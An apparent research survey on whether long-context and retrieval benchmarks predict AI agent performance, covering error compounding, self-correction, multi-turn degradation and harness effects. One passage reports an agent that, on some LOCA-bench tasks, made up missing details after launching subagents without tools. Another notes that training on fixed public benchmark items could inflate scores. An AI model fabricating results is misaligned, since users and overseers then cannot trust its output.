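Of the 100 items for SWE-bench Multimodal, 38 come from benchmarks that require a model to combine information across a long input, compared with 4 for SWE-bench Verified and none for GAIA or SWT-Bench. The low counts for the last three don't necessarily mean that long-context ability hardly matters on them.

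The items show what separates good agents from bad ones, which may be quite different from what the work requires. SWE-bench Verified consists entirely of text, yet more than 60 of the 100 items selected for it are visual puzzles or questions about images of web pages. Song and colleagues suggest that these items separate the leading models most sharply, and they say few items test writing code because most of the models can already do it. Retrieval items could be missing for the same reason, even if the work depends on retrieval.

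Only two of the 19 benchmarks in PACE's pool have long inputs, one on following instructions and one on finding relevant code in a repository. The pool includes neither MRCR nor an ordinary needle test, so PACE doesn't directly test whether a retrieval score predicts agent performance.

Including questions with very long inputs can make static scores worse at predicting agent performance. *APTBench* (2025) turns agent tasks into static questions for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The scores correlate strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, and more strongly when the questions with very long inputs are left out. The proposed explanation is that some base models handle long inputs badly, which lowers their scores on those questions. Later training may fix some of this weakness, in which case the long questions would penalise base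 models for a problem that their finished versions don't have.

### What could go wrong with PACE

Leaving out one model at a time is a weaker check than it sounds, because 11 of the 14 have a related model in the group. When PACE predicts Claude Opus 4.6's score, for example, its data already include Opus 4.5. Leaving out all of one company's models at a time would show how accurately PACE predicts scores for an unfamiliar kind of model. Song and colleagues warn that the error may grow for models with a different design or training method, and they recommend updating the group regularly.

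All the agent scores come from one harness, OpenHands, and three of the four benchmarks are about software. A buyer with a different harness, or one that rewrites the user's request between rounds, can't assume the same 100 items will work. Song and colleagues also tune the balance between the two lists on held-out models. If those models also supply the final results, the errors in the table are somewhat too low.

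If the 100 items stay fixed and public, a developer could also easily raise a model's predicted agent score by training it on them, without making it a better agent. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the items private or replacing them from time to time.

### Does long-context training improve agents?

If long-context skills matter in agent tasks, training a model in them should make it a better agent, even if retrieval scores don't rank different models well. Several recent experiments suggest that this training does help.

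Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Engineering*, trained models on about 14,000 static problems with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. The problems include finding needles that share no words with the question, combining facts from several documents, and solving mathematics problems whose numbers are scattered through a long text. After this training, a small model that others had already trained as an agent scored 4.8 points higher on GAIA and 7.0 points higher on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. In the 165-question version of GAIA that PACE uses, 4.8 points would be only eight questions.

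*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds training problems from the trajectories of real agents. Some require the model to retrieve one of several similar search results, some to combine evidence from different steps, and some to work out what a file contained after a series of edits. All three kinds improved a 14-billion-parameter model on all 12 agent benchmarks, compared with the same model without this stage of training.

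That comparison favors the method, since the extra stage also included 30 billion tokens of ordinary text and code. In a fairer comparison, the baseline had the same amount of training but with the trajectories in their original form, and the mix of all three kinds of problem still did better. Turning the trajectories into long-context problems therefore seems to have helped.

The size of a model's gain on a retrieval test poorly predicts its gain on agent tasks. The training in *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) raised a model's score on MRCR, a retrieval test, by 31.7 points, but its score on a test of an agent's stored memory by only 5.8. *GoLongRL* (2026) also reports overall gains in agent memory for two model sizes.

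Even among versions of one model, the link between long-context scores and agent performance depends on the task. Peng and colleagues find that different long-context skills are associated with different agent skills. For example, answering questions from evidence is associated with understanding code and planning. Four versions of their 14-billion-parameter model ranked in the same order by gains on a needle test as by gains on a Chinese version of BrowseComp. But four models have only 24 possible orders, so chance alone would produce a perfect match about 4% of the time.

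### Why a mix predicts better than one test

MRCR's correlation of 0.09 in General AgentBench does not contradict PACE's 0.81. MRCR is a single kind of task and was not designed to predict agent scores, whereas PACE selects its items from many kinds of task for that purpose.

A simple formula shows how much variety can help. Suppose we average *k* tests, each of which has a correlation of *r* with agent scores and *q* with each of the others. The average then has a correlation with agent scores of

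*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*q*).

If seven tests each have a correlation of *r* = 0.4 with agent performance, the gain from averaging them depends on *q*, the correlation between the tests. For seven versions of a needle test, with *q* = 0.8, averaging raises the correlation with agent performance only to 0.44. For tests of quite different skills, with *q* = 0.2, it rises to 0.71, because each test measures a different part of what makes a good agent, and the parts of the scores unrelated to agent performance tend to cancel out.

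The General AgentBench results partly fit this explanation. HELMET has seven kinds of task and predicts the order of the agents better than MRCR, which has one. LongBench v2 is also varied but reaches only 0.34, so variety can't explain everything. The tests also differ in difficulty and scoring method.

Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same models. The simplest way would be to run MRCR on PACE's 14 models and see how well its scores alone predict the four agent benchmarks, then add it to the pool of 19 other benchmarks and see whether the predictions improve. MRCR could predict poorly alone and still improve the combined predictions if it measures something the others miss.

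## Why a model's own mistakes differ from noise in its input

In a static test, a model misled by a distractor gets that question wrong, but the mistake doesn't affect the next question. An agent's mistake stays in its notes, files or next query, so the damage depends on both how often the model makes mistakes and how long they last. Two models that make mistakes equally often get the same static score, even if one soon corrects its mistakes and the other builds on them.

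### Two models that both score 92%

A small calculation shows how far apart two such models can end up. Suppose an agent's history is either clean or corrupted, and the agent answers correctly only if it is clean. In each round, a clean history becomes corrupted with probability *e*, and the agent repairs a corrupted one with probability *r*. If *P*(*n*) is the chance that the history is clean after *n* rounds, then

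*P*(*n* + 1) = (1 − *e*)*P*(*n*) + *r*(1 − *P*(*n*)) = *r* + (1 − *e* − *r*)*P*(*n*).

The chance stops changing when it reaches *r*/(*e* + *r*), because errors and repairs then balance. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from that value by 1 − *e* − *r*. An agent that starts with a clean history is *e*/(*e* + *r*) away from it, so

*P*(*n*) = *r*/(*e* + *r*) + [*e*/(*e* + *r*)](1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

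After one round this comes to 1 − *e*, whatever *r* is. With *e* = 0.08, the scores are:

| Rounds | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 3 | 87% | 79% | 78% |
| 10 | 86% | 54% | 43% |
| 20 | 86% | 42% | 19% |

A single-pass score measures *e* but not *r*, and a short multi-round test adds little. After three rounds, the first two models differ by 8 points, but with 100 questions each, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points.

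A lower error rate may not make up for slow repair. A model with *e* = 0.04 and *r* = 0.05 would get the highest score on the static test, 96%, but fall to 62% after twenty rounds, far behind the model that scored 92% and repairs half its corrupted histories each round.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work out the case where a model never repairs its mistakes. With accuracy *p* per step, the chance of *n* correct steps is again *p*ⁿ, which drops to one half at *n* = ln 0.5/ln *p*. That is about 8 steps at 92% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. A gain in accuracy too small to show up on most static tests can therefore let a model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

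The two-state model is heavily simplified. It uses the same *e* and *r* for every question and round, although some questions are much easier to get wrong than others. It treats a slightly vague note and a deleted file as equally bad. It assumes that one static question is as hard as one round of agent work, and that an agent with a corrupted history never gets the answer right by luck. It also treats a history with one mistake the same as one with ten, although experiments suggest that the difference matters.

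### More errors after errors

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

Seven small open models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They would have scored almost full marks on a retrieval test using the same dictionary. They struggled when they had to do both tasks and keep a running total. Even Qwen3-32B, the most reliable of the seven, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

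To separate the effect of length from the effect of past mistakes, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, one early error would have made every later answer count as a mistake.

The small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained only correct answers, which shows the effect of length. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Open models with over 200 billion parameters largely avoided the length effect, which is what long-context tests measure, and stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns when the history was correct. But they too got worse as errors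 entered the history.

The proposed explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not affect their accuracy. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of context because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the latest turns in context helped, but this task needs nothing older than the last total. An agent that dropped its oldest turns might lose the user's instructions.

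It is harder to say how common self-conditioning is in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA resembled it, as did 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on simulated household tasks. But they looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes, and an agent can repeat a mistake because the task is too hard for it, not because the first mistake caused the second.

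### A wrong count that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes close to measuring *e* and *r* separately. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processes a ledger of 400 records, one per message. Each reply has to include the number of records so far, so the model only needs to add one to its previous count. In 20 runs, or 8,000 replies, it never got the count wrong.

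Serval then altered one of the model's past replies, at about step 100, by adding 10 to the count. In all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number, and in none had it recovered 16 to 20 steps later, although the jump was in its context. The model's error rate and repair rate were both about zero, and the repair rate could not be inferred from its perfect record. When the harness stated the correct count before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

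Ordinary noise in the input can cause the first mistake. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model's count went wrong in every run and rarely recovered. On one of the two machines in the study, 5,072 of 8,000 counts were wrong. The same text had little or no effect on the rest of each reply, which the model could work out from the current record alone. This result comes from one small model on a very simple task, but an agent that rewrites its notes every round depends on its own previous output in much the same way.

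### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that reviewing an answer sometimes made it worse. Those models are long out of date, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, describes the disagreement over self-correction as unresolved.

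Part of the answer depends on whose mistake it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is its own rather than the user's, so a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not start to. Tsui attributes this to training examples that rarely show self-correction. Training on 5,306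 examples of corrections removed about three-quarters of the blind spot.

Planted errors may make this problem look easier to fix than it is. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made on their own and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presumably most of these mistakes came from missing knowledge or a misunderstanding, which a reminder to look again can't fix. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a more hopeful result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They found that many open models correct errors in their own reasoning within a single answer, but those errors were also planted, so the same caution applies.

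Agents on more realistic tasks repair a small share of their mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged each step of Qwen3-8B's work on two sets of multi-turn tool-use tasks. The agent later recovered from 18.74% of its wrong steps, and it fixed every error in 14.19% of the runs that had any. These figures count repairs made at any later point in a run, so the repair rate per round must be lower.

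*When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 agent runs that contain errors. The agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 20.6% when they recovered from none, and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. One unrecovered error seems to do as much damage as several. But agents probably also recover more often on easier tasks, so recovery may not explain the whole gap. When agents made the same type of error twice and recovered both times, the second recovery took no longer than the first in 79.4% of cases, so a successful recovery in the history may make the next one easier.

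Mistakes are harder to repair when their symptoms appear late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then the agent has based other work on the mistake, and the step that needs fixing is well before the one where the problem became visible.

### Lost in conversation

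*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* shows similar damage in tasks that mostly have no long text to search. The researchers split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user reveals one message at a time. In one example, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers after the first two facts will say three hours. When the user then mentions the melting, the model has to drop that answer and calculate that Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

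Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Splitting the instruction accounts for little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their score when they got the same pieces as a list in one message. Only one of the six tasks involves long documents.

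Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. We would expect this if an early guess, right or wrong by chance, often determines how the rest of the conversation goes.

The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others, which seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. In the running-total task, each message gives a complete instruction that the model can carry out without relying on its past answers. In a conversation, the model has to combine facts from several messages that are mixed in with its own guesses. Reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

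The best evidence that the earlier replies do harm comes from restating the user's messages at the end of the conversation. This raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces as a list with no conversation before it. In both cases the model had all the facts in one place just before it answered, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation.

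### Blaming the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, confirm the drop on newer models but dispute the cause. They put the pieces in a natural order and used four of the six tasks. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They attribute the drop to ambiguity in the user's messages, which they argue a larger model cannot fix because the information it needs is not in the conversation.

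This is hard to accept for the last turn, because the simulated user has revealed everything by then. In their remedy, a second model rewrites the conversation as one complete request and passes it on, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. But this also fits the rival explanation, because the model that answers never sees its own earlier replies, and one of the example rules for the rewriting is to ignore them. They have a stronger point about the simulated user, who never objects when the model makes a wrong assumption. A real user often would, and so would correct some of the mistakes that the test leaves in place.

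A more direct test is to remove the model's replies and keep the user's messages. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. All five models scored lower when the instruction came in pieces, with drops of 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok had the highest score on complete instructions, but Luna's score dropped the least.

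The researchers then replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, a net gain of 108 answers in 1,924, or almost 6 percentage points. Some of these changes are due to chance. When the researchers repeated 60 of their most influential single-reply edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

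The effect also depended heavily on the task. Replacing the replies with placeholders raised scores by 0.223 on function calls and lowered them by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is often worth keeping. Padding the placeholders to the length of the original replies made no difference on average, so the benefit does not come from a shorter input.

The same problem appears in real conversations. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model flagged 14.3% of 729 GPT-5.2 replies for carrying over something wrong or unwanted from an earlier reply. In one example, a user who has code for one method of plotting data asks for a different method, and the new code includes a setting that belongs to the old one. The researchers replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length and regenerated 96 of the flagged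 replies, and the judge flagged none of the new versions. That was partly bound to happen, since a model cannot carry over a mistake from text that is gone, but the result shows that length alone doesn't produce this kind of error.

A developer can train much of this weakness away. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) train a model to respond to an instruction split across several turns as it already does to the complete instruction. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance in conversation, and their single-turn ability stayed largely the same. A model could therefore have nearly equal static scores before and after this training but very different scores in conversation.

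### When another round helps

So far the agent has started with a clean history and had only mistakes to gain. A real agent often starts without the evidence it needs, and another search can find it. We can include this by letting *r* stand for the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one, whether by fixing a note or by finding a missing passage. If the agent would be right with probability *s* before the extra rounds, then

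*P*(*n*) = *r*/(*e* + *r*) + [*s* − *r*/(*e* + *r*)](1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

Another round raises the score when *r*/*e* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*) and lowers it when *r*/*e* is smaller. An agent that is right half the time gains from another round if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. An agent that is right 90% of the time gains only if it is more than nine times as likely. This may help explain why extra rounds did harm in HaystackCraft, where scores began high.

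Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, tested the opposite situation. They wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels, many of them too long for most of the models' context windows, and removed any question that a leading model could answer from memory. Each model answered in three ways. In one it received the three passages of 512 tokens that best matched the question. In another it could search up to eight times, with queries of its own, before it answered. In the third it received the whole book. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

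| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 47.6 | 64.8 | most books too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8 | 40.3 | most books too long |

Repeated searching raised average accuracy across all models from 48.1% with one search to 55.8%. The models had a lot to gain, mostly because the three passages from one search often lacked the answer. Of the questions that no model could answer after one search, at least one model answered 72.6% when it could search again. DeepSeek-R1 is the clear exception. It started from the same passages as the others but lost 8.5 points.

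On books that fit in the context window, reading the whole book worked even better than repeated searching, by 4.4 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 19 points. GPT-4.1 mini can also take in a million tokens, but it did no better with the whole book than with searches.

As longer books were added to the test, accuracy fell by 5.5 points with repeated searching, 6.3 with the whole book and 6.8 with a single search. These drops differ by only about a point, and only 165 questions are about books under 128,000 tokens, so it would be risky to conclude that searching protects a model from the effects of length.

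In these results, two static scores also differ widely in how well they predict the same agent score, the one for repeated searching. The first is the score for a single search, which is in effect a static test. Its rank correlation with the repeated-search score is only 0.21 across the 16 model configurations, perhaps because the single-search scores are close together. The second is the score for reading whole books. Among the five configurations that could read nearly all the books whole, its rank correlation with the repeated-search score is 0.9. With so few configurations, chance alone would produce an order that close about 4% of the time, but a demanding static test on the same material seems to have predicted the repeated-search score well here.

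A model's ability to detect that it lacks the answer also matters more when it can search again. Du and colleagues measured how often each model was wrong when it answered after one search instead of saying that it could not. Models that were wrong less often tended to do worse on the single-search test (a rank correlation of −0.5) and better with repeated searching (0.6). A guess will sometimes be right in a single pass, but in a loop, guessing ends the search too early.

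Accuracy also fell for every model as agents made more searches. Harder questions need more searches, so this does not show that the later searches lowered accuracy.

Extra rounds should therefore help when the first input lacks something the agent can find, or when the task itself exposes mistakes. A coding agent that runs its tests gets an error message it did not write, much like the correct count that Serval's harness supplied. The agent's own mistakes should outweigh any benefit from extra rounds when the evidence was there from the start and each round puts more of the agent's own text between the model and its sources. These mistakes do the most harm when their results look normal, like the accurate articles about the wrong Tonga.

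Some mistakes also change files or settings, so a model can notice the error and still be unable to undo it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the harness save the agent's context and working environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates with several models and harnesses. The repair rate therefore depends partly on the harness, and can differ widely for the same model across products.

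## Choosing a test in which the agent's actions build the context

In HaystackCraft, the model writes its own queries, but every haystack includes the articles it needs. A working agent may miss what it needs, because it has to open the right file or search the right database itself. What it reads next also depends on what it has done so far. Several kinds of test come closer to this. The more of the text an agent fetches or writes itself, the more realistic the test, but the harder it is to give two models the same material and to explain why one did worse.

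### Questions about a finished log

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps full control of the text by having a program do the agent's work in advance. The program plays a game in which it tries to identify a hidden Pokémon. In each round it searches a database by attribute, gets a list of candidates and makes a guess. The game replies with the guessed Pokémon's attributes, marking which ones match and whether the hidden Pokémon's numbers are higher or lower. The researchers lengthen the log by chaining related games or changing how detailed the clues are.

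The model under test then receives the whole log and one question about it, such as how often a value appears in the game's replies or which Pokémon fits all the clues. The logs run from 32,000 to 4 million tokens, though the main results stop at 2 million. There are 32 types of question, with 800 questions at each length.

This tests how well a model reads an agent's history, not how well it acts on it. The model didn't choose the searches or guesses in the log, and the test ends when it answers. If it misreads a clue, it gets one question wrong, whereas an agent that misread the same clue might spend the next fifty rounds looking for the wrong Pokémon. The log includes wrong guesses, but the game marks each one as wrong, while self-generated distractors usually have no such label.

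The test does cover something that needles in essays leave out, which is that much of what an agent reads is machine output. The researchers made two versions of the logs with similar total lengths. In one, the database returns only the candidates that match all the attributes in a search, so the log has hundreds of short rounds. In the other, it returns a full list for each attribute, so the log has fewer rounds but much longer tool results. GPT-4.1 got these scores at 128,000 tokens:

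| Log | Question is about | Tokens to go through for the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rounds, long results | The game's replies | 536 | 68.2% |
| Many rounds, short results | The game's replies | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many rounds, short results | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Few rounds, long results | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

For the same model at the same length, accuracy ranges from 25% to 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the amount of text a model has to go through to collect the evidence for one question (third column). Accuracy falls as that amount rises, though the questions also differ in other ways, such as how much counting they require.

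A second comparison shows how much familiar names help. In half of the logs, codes such as "Item_84" and "A1V1" replace the Pokémon and their attributes. GPT-4.1 identified the hidden Pokémon in roughly 30% to 40% of the shorter logs with real names, but nearly every model scored close to zero on the same task with codes. The researchers conclude that models rely on prior knowledge of Pokémon. That is probably part of the reason, but codes that differ by one character are also easier to mix up than "Fire" and "Water".

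Grok-4.1 held up best among the models tested, averaging above 50 even at 2 million tokens. GPT-4.1 dropped below 30 at 1 million.

### The same task with more data

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has the agent carry out tasks in an environment whose size the researchers control. In one task, the agent has to find the dates of all final exams on a course website and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet sorted by start time. A generator fills the website and the inbox. The researchers can set it to produce a few courses or many, and to add complications such as courses without an exam. The agent's instructions stay the same.

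The size of each environment is the number of tokens in the combined results of the necessary tool calls, which a script makes. There are 15 tasks at seven sizes from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each, so each model does 75 runs at each size. The websites, inboxes and databases are local copies that behave like the real services, so they don't change between runs. At the end of a run, a program checks the final state of the environment, and the agent either passes or fails.

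These are the success rates, in per cent, at five of the seven sizes:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
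| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

The first three are proprietary frontier models and the other four are open. The two groups score almost the same at 8,000 tokens, averaging 77% and 75%, but at 128,000 tokens they average 31% and 12%. Differences in context windows can't explain most of this gap. It is already 15 points at 32,000 tokens, which fits easily in every model's window, and MiniMax-M2.1 and GLM-4.7 have the same 200,000-token window as Claude. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a special case because its window holds only 130,000 tokens, and when a run outgrew it, the harness kept only the most recent text. If the harness did this literally, it cut the instructions first.

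The models' scores in small environments barely predict their ranking in large ones. The rank correlation between the 8,000-token and 128,000-token columns is −0.16, and GPT-5.2 rises from fifth at 8,000 tokens to first at 128,000. With seven models the uncertainty is large, but the results suggest that a live agent test isn't necessarily a better guide than a needle test, and that the size of the test environment also matters.

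Claude's published average of 68.1% leaves out its result at 256,000 tokens, while the other models' averages include theirs. Including it lowers Claude's average to 60.5%, which is still the highest. With 75 runs, a score near 35% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.2 or Claude is better at 128,000 tokens.

Zeng and colleagues read the agents' trajectories to see what went wrong. One agent had to list every product in an online shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 products, found none that qualified and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another ignored an instruction to keep a file's column names. A third read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

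A static test could catch the last kind of error but not the first, because the tester would already have put all the products in the input. Stopping too soon seems to have been common. As the environments grew beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents made hardly any more tool calls. In 128,000-token environments, Gemini 3 Flash's average trajectory was only 101,000 tokens, including everything the model wrote, so it can't have read all the data in a typical run.

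The tradeoff is that LOCA-bench doesn't fully control for the amount of work. A larger environment can mean more work as well as more text, since extra courses have their own exams. An agent that handled each exam correctly 99% of the time would complete a schedule of ten exams in 90% of runs and a schedule of a hundred in 37%, even if longer inputs had no effect on it. The falling scores therefore reflect both the longer context and the longer job. Someone choosing an agent may not need to separate the two effects.

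### What the harness changed

Because the agent works in a live environment, a tester can also keep the model and the task and change the harness. Zeng and colleagues tried six changes at 128,000 tokens. Three delete or shorten old text: clearing old tool results, clearing the model's old reasoning, and compaction. The other three give the model a running count of the space left in its context, files for notes, or the ability to call tools from code it writes.

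| Harness | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clears old tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clears old reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Shows remaining space | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Note files | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Tool calls from code | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Calling tools from code is the only change that clearly helped all three. The model writes a short program that goes through every page of products and returns only those that qualify, instead of fetching and reading the pages one at a time. The program doesn't stop early, and most of the data never enters the context window. Claude Opus 4.5 also improved, from 34.0% to 40.0%. The average gain across the four models is 9.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 if the runs are independent.

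Most of the other differences are too small to interpret on their own. GPT-5.2's loss from compaction, for example, is two runs out of 75. The harness also compacted GPT-5.2's context only when it reached 200,000 tokens, and the model's trajectories in the plain harness averaged 141,000 tokens, so many runs probably never triggered compaction. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much information compaction loses.

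The same change can help one model and hurt another. Showing the remaining space raised Gemini's score by 12 points and cut DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 4.0%. A buyer who chooses the best model and the best harness separately may therefore not get the best combination.

The harness can have a large effect on scores, as Claude's results show. Claude scored 26.7% in the Claude Agent harness, which has compaction and can start subagents (copies of the model that each do part of the job). This was lower than its score in the plain harness. On some tasks it started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context on their useless reports, and eventually made up some of the missing details. With Anthropic's own version of tool calls from code, it scored 49.3%. The difference of almost 23 points is larger than the 17-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in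 the plain harness.

The memory systems in AgentLongBench did less well. Fang and colleagues combined one small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a standard retriever and with three systems that store and recall parts of the history. At most lengths, the model did better when it read the whole log. One of the systems, MemoryOS, was slightly ahead at 32,000 tokens but fell behind at longer lengths. The benchmark's puzzles are especially hard for any system that compresses the history, because the model needs every clue and can't go back to the database for a lost one.

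### Making the agent keep going

In LOCA-bench, the agent decides when it has finished. In some of their General AgentBench experiments, Li and colleagues did not let the agent decide, much as in HaystackCraft's enforced setting. They set a budget of accumulated context, such as 96,000 tokens, and prompted the agent to continue whenever it tried to stop before reaching it. They started a new run from the original question for each budget.

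They wanted to find the point at which more work stops paying off, which they call the scaling plateau. For each question *i*, they take the difference between the results at two neighbouring budgets, *d*ᵢ, which is 1 if the agent goes from wrong to right, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change. From the average difference *d̄* they calculate a cautious lower estimate of the gain,

*C* = *d̄* − 1.645 × *σ* × √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)),

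where *σ* is the standard error from a bootstrap, *n* is the number of questions in the test and *N* is the number in the full benchmarks they come from. If *C* is above zero, they count the step as a real gain. The plateau is the budget that the agent reaches with its last real gain.

Their worked example is Qwen3-235B on search tasks:

| Budget | 64K | 80K | 96K | 112K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
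| Accuracy | 5.1% | 12.6% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 18.1% |

The first three steps count as gains and the last has a *C* of −4.5 points, so the plateau is at 112,000 tokens.

The plateau shows only that the test detected no further gain, which is weaker than showing that the model had begun to get worse. The last step lowers the score by about four questions out of nearly 200. The published *C* implies that about ten questions changed, with three going from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The plateau's position also depends on the number of questions. With fewer questions, *σ* is larger, so a modest gain is less likely to pass and the plateau tends to appear earlier for the same model.

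The researchers also followed ten questions across the budgets and found that the agent's answers to many of them switched back and forth between right and wrong. They suggest that the growing history interferes with answers the agent had found earlier. That may well happen, but this experiment can't show it directly because every budget is a new run, so the agent at 112,000 tokens never had the answer from the run at 96,000. The researchers acknowledge that some of the changes would appear even if they had run the same budget twice.

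Across five models and four types of task, the best score came at a budget below the largest in 17 of 20 cases. With five budgets, chance alone would produce about 16, so this is not strong evidence against long runs. The tool-use tasks are more convincing. Four of the five models did worse at 128,000 tokens than at 64,000, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 48.9% to 30.3%. Some of these tasks involve serving a simulated customer, and once an agent has done what the customer wanted, it can do little in the extra rounds except make the result worse.

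*SealQA*, a benchmark with noisy search results, reports a similar result for extra reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o-series models did not reliably improve when they reasoned more, and their scores often levelled off or fell early.

Li and colleagues then tried two remedies with Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on coding and tool-use tasks. In one, the agent summarises its progress before each new turn. In the other, GPT-5 checks the work and the agent revises it. They conclude that both remedies raise the curve without changing its shape, so the plateau remains.

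The paper's figures support only part of this. Checking by GPT-5 gave a higher score than simply continuing in 19 of 20 comparisons and tied in the other. Summaries gave a higher score in only 5 of 20. (For Gemini on tool use, the scores with summaries are exactly 1.2 points lower at all five budgets, which looks more like an error in the table than a measurement.) Gemini's tool-use score also fell less between the smallest and largest budgets when GPT-5 checked its work (11.7 points) than when it simply continued (18.6 points).

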